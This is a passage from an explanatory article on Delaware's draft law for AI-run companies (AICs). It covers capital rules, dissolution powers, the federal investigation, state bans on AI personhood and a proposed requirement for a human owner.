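Even an applicant that fit the bill's wording would need approval from a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. The committee could demand any information it thought necessary, add conditions for applicants and reject them without an ordinary appeal. Each applicant would have to explain how its test would benefit the public and swear that it could shut down its AI agent. If the committee learned that A and B owned each other, it would very likely reject the application.

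A founder could apply while still owning A and leave after the committee had approved the test. The draft regulates transfers of the AIC's membership, which must go to a single new member and appear in a public filing, but it has no similar rule for a change in who owns the member. It would be sensible for the committee to require participants to report such changes, though the draft leaves that to its discretion.

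Participants may also ask for exemptions from provisions of the Delaware Code. An applicant could ask the committee to waive the rule that dissolves an LLC with no members. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice seem very unlikely to agree, but the draft does not bar the committee from waiving that rule.

### Money in and money out

The draft never requires an AIC to make a distribution. The AI agent or the member "may" decide to make one, but the draft sets a minimum that the AIC must keep.

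An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. It must also be able to pay its debts when they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $200,000 and the storage service has $1 million in assets, mostly cash, and $300,000 in debts. It must keep more than $500,000, so it could distribute just under $500,000. It could also distribute nothing and let the balance grow.

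An AIC would still be a poor place to accumulate wealth, because the trial is short. Each test must finish within 24 months, and the Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. At $100,000 a year, the service would save about $200,000 before its test ended. When an AIC winds up, it pays its debts and the remainder goes to its member. If that member were one of two LLCs that own each other, the $200,000 would pass to a company with no expiry date and no human owner.

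The draft treats an AIC as a partnership for Delaware tax, although a partnership normally needs at least two partners and an AIC can have only one member. State law can't determine its federal tax status, so the founder would still need to choose corporate taxation or work out who should report its income.

### More ways to close it

Delaware could close an AIC far more easily than a solvent, law-abiding LLC that nobody has grounds to sue. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for reasons that include too little capital, unlawful activity, business outside its stated purpose and 30 days without an AI agent.

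The Secretary of State, who would administer the trial, could act even faster by removing a participant and ordering the AIC to dissolve. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to think that the participant was doing something "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". The participant could appeal to the committee, but the draft rules out ordinary judicial review after that. An official who disliked ownerless wealth could plausibly use this power against an AIC that had broken no other rule.

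The draft also makes an AIC easier to recognise. Its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, which addresses LoPucki's complaint that an LLC's name doesn't show what makes its decisions. Its founding document must name its member, which Delaware does not require of ordinary LLCs. The registered agent must keep a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so a founder could not set up an agent solely to serve AICs.

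Quinn points out that the draft exempts many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. If the committee asked who owned an AIC's parent company, it could share the answer with other regulators, but journalists would have no right to see it.

A founder who wants no human owner therefore has little reason to apply. According to Spotlight Delaware, Zeberkiewicz sees the main attraction as a liability shield for the owner. An ownerless storage service has no owner to protect, and its founder could avoid the committee by forming an ordinary LLC. The draft would add a supervised form of AI-run company but leave Delaware's LLC and trust statutes unchanged, so the unsupervised forms would remain available.

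### The supporters' case

John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay on giving AI a legal form, now runs the company Norm Ai. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argued for the plan in *Fortune*. They say software can already trade on its own and a ban would fail. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) expect such businesses to move offshore, out of reach of any court, if America offers them no accountable legal form. The trial would let Delaware monitor these businesses, with "capital tied to liability" and the power to shut them down.

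Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told a meeting in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong, and that this was a problem for "ordinary Delawareans" on the other side of the deal. But Morgan Stanley is a legal person that a customer can sue. Accountability is much less clear for a business with no established company behind it, and such a business is the least likely to volunteer for a supervised trial.

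Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are more convincing when they argue that the tests would produce evidence. No one has yet seen how an AI-run company behaves in a contract dispute or a bankruptcy, and the committee would have to publish a report on its findings within six months of the last test. Legislators would learn something from even a few failures that they couldn't learn from legal argument.

Both of them also have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, and Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit" to the state's finances. The draft sets the annual tax at $1,000, so 100,000 AICs would bring in $100 million, or roughly 5% of what Delaware now collects from companies. LoPucki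 had this sort of incentive in mind when warning about competition for registrations, although Delaware has proposed stricter rules here than it applies to LLCs.

### Comer's investigation

The plan has met opposition in Washington. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents. The committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation into the plan's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency".

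Comer mainly worries that owners and investors could escape liability for harm their AI causes. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he also asked about safety assessments and the role of industry, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

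There is reason to ask about industry's role in the bill. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency with a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the bill. *Fortune*'s headline on 13 July named Norm Ai as a partner, but the headline of a version dated the next day, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, did not mention the company.

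The complaint about liability is harder to judge, because the draft protects the member but makes exceptions. The member is generally not responsible for what the AIC does, provided the AIC had adequate capital at the time. But the member can be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or allowed business that the member should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" loosely enough to include cases where the member should have known that the conduct was illegal.

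A less noticed clause might remove much of the member's protection. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the storage service has $1 million and no debts, the minimum is $200,000, and a court orders it to pay $3 million for destroyed files. The member would owe it about $2.2 million, which is $2 million to cover the rest of the judgment and $200,000 to restore the minimum. But another clause frees the member from the AIC's debts, and a court would have to decide how to reconcile the two. The drafters need to rewrite the duty if they meant to limit the member's risk, but if they intended it as written, Baker's criticism is too harsh.

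Either way, the duty protects customers only as far as the member can pay. An applicant must prove at the start that it has adequate capital of its own, but an LLC that later ran out of money could pay nothing, and the customers could not normally pursue its owners.

Comer and the critics worry about people who take the profits and avoid the blame, but in an ownerless company nobody takes the profits. A federal law that made owners pay for harm would not affect such a company unless it also required companies to have owners. According to TechSpot, Meyer's office told the news site Ars Technica in late October that it was reviewing Comer's letter.

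Federal legislation would not bind other countries. A bill on AI-run companies went to Argentina's Congress in May 2026, and President Javier Milei has defended it against criticism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For the storage service, the important point in any such law is who may hold the shares. If another company can hold them, requiring every company to have a shareholder does not guarantee that a human owns anything.

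### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, three of the four states that ban AI personhood, passed their laws between 2022 and 2024. Idaho's law provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and its longer list includes plants and bodies of water. North Dakota excludes AI from its definition of a "person". The lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about business.

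None of these laws would stop the storage company, because its legal person is the LLC, not the program. Utah passed a statute for blockchain LLCs only a year before its personhood law, so its legislators evidently saw no conflict between letting software help run a company and refusing to treat software as a person.

North Dakota's approach could have a marginal effect. LLC statutes commonly define a manager as a "person", so a founder in North Dakota probably could not name an AI program as manager. Bayern's version works without a manager, so its founder would not need to name the program as one.

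The Delaware draft comes closer to what these states object to, because it counts an AI agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager of an AIC. If an AIC did business in Idaho, an opponent could argue that the state must not recognise such a manager. An Idaho court could avoid the argument by treating the AIC as the person and its manager as an internal matter for Delaware. The label also gives the agent very few rights. Under the draft, the agent cannot own property, and only the member may sue in the AIC's name.

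Ohio's House Bill 469 of 2025 was aimed more directly at control. As introduced, it barred AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in any similar role. This would rule out an AIC formed in Ohio. It would also apply to the storage company if following a program's output counts as giving the program a "similar role". A judge could easily decide that it does, since the program makes every decision a manager would make. The founder could avoid this by forming the LLC in another state.

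A rule against AI managers also fails to address companies that nobody owns. Under the Ohio bill, a human manager could still carry out the program's instructions in such a company.

### Requiring an owner people can find

The A-corp that scholars have proposed better resolves the question that Delaware's draft leaves open. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, a requirement that two LLCs owning each other could not meet.

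Delaware could borrow the idea without redesigning its bill. A clause could require every AIC to name the humans who ultimately own its member and to report any change within, say, 30 days. The draft already sets a five-day deadline for telling the registered agent about a new member representative. The Secretary of State could then treat an AIC with no ultimate human owner as one with no member, which would dissolve it. Unless Delaware made an exception, an LLC owned by a purpose trust would also fail this test, as would a nonprofit without members, so the rule may be broader than legislators want.

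The clause would also need to set a minimum stake, or an owner with a nominal stake would satisfy it. It would apply only to companies that chose to become AICs. To cover the storage company, Delaware would have to put a similar clause in its ordinary LLC statute, which applies to far more businesses and brings in far more of the state's revenue than a 30-month trial.
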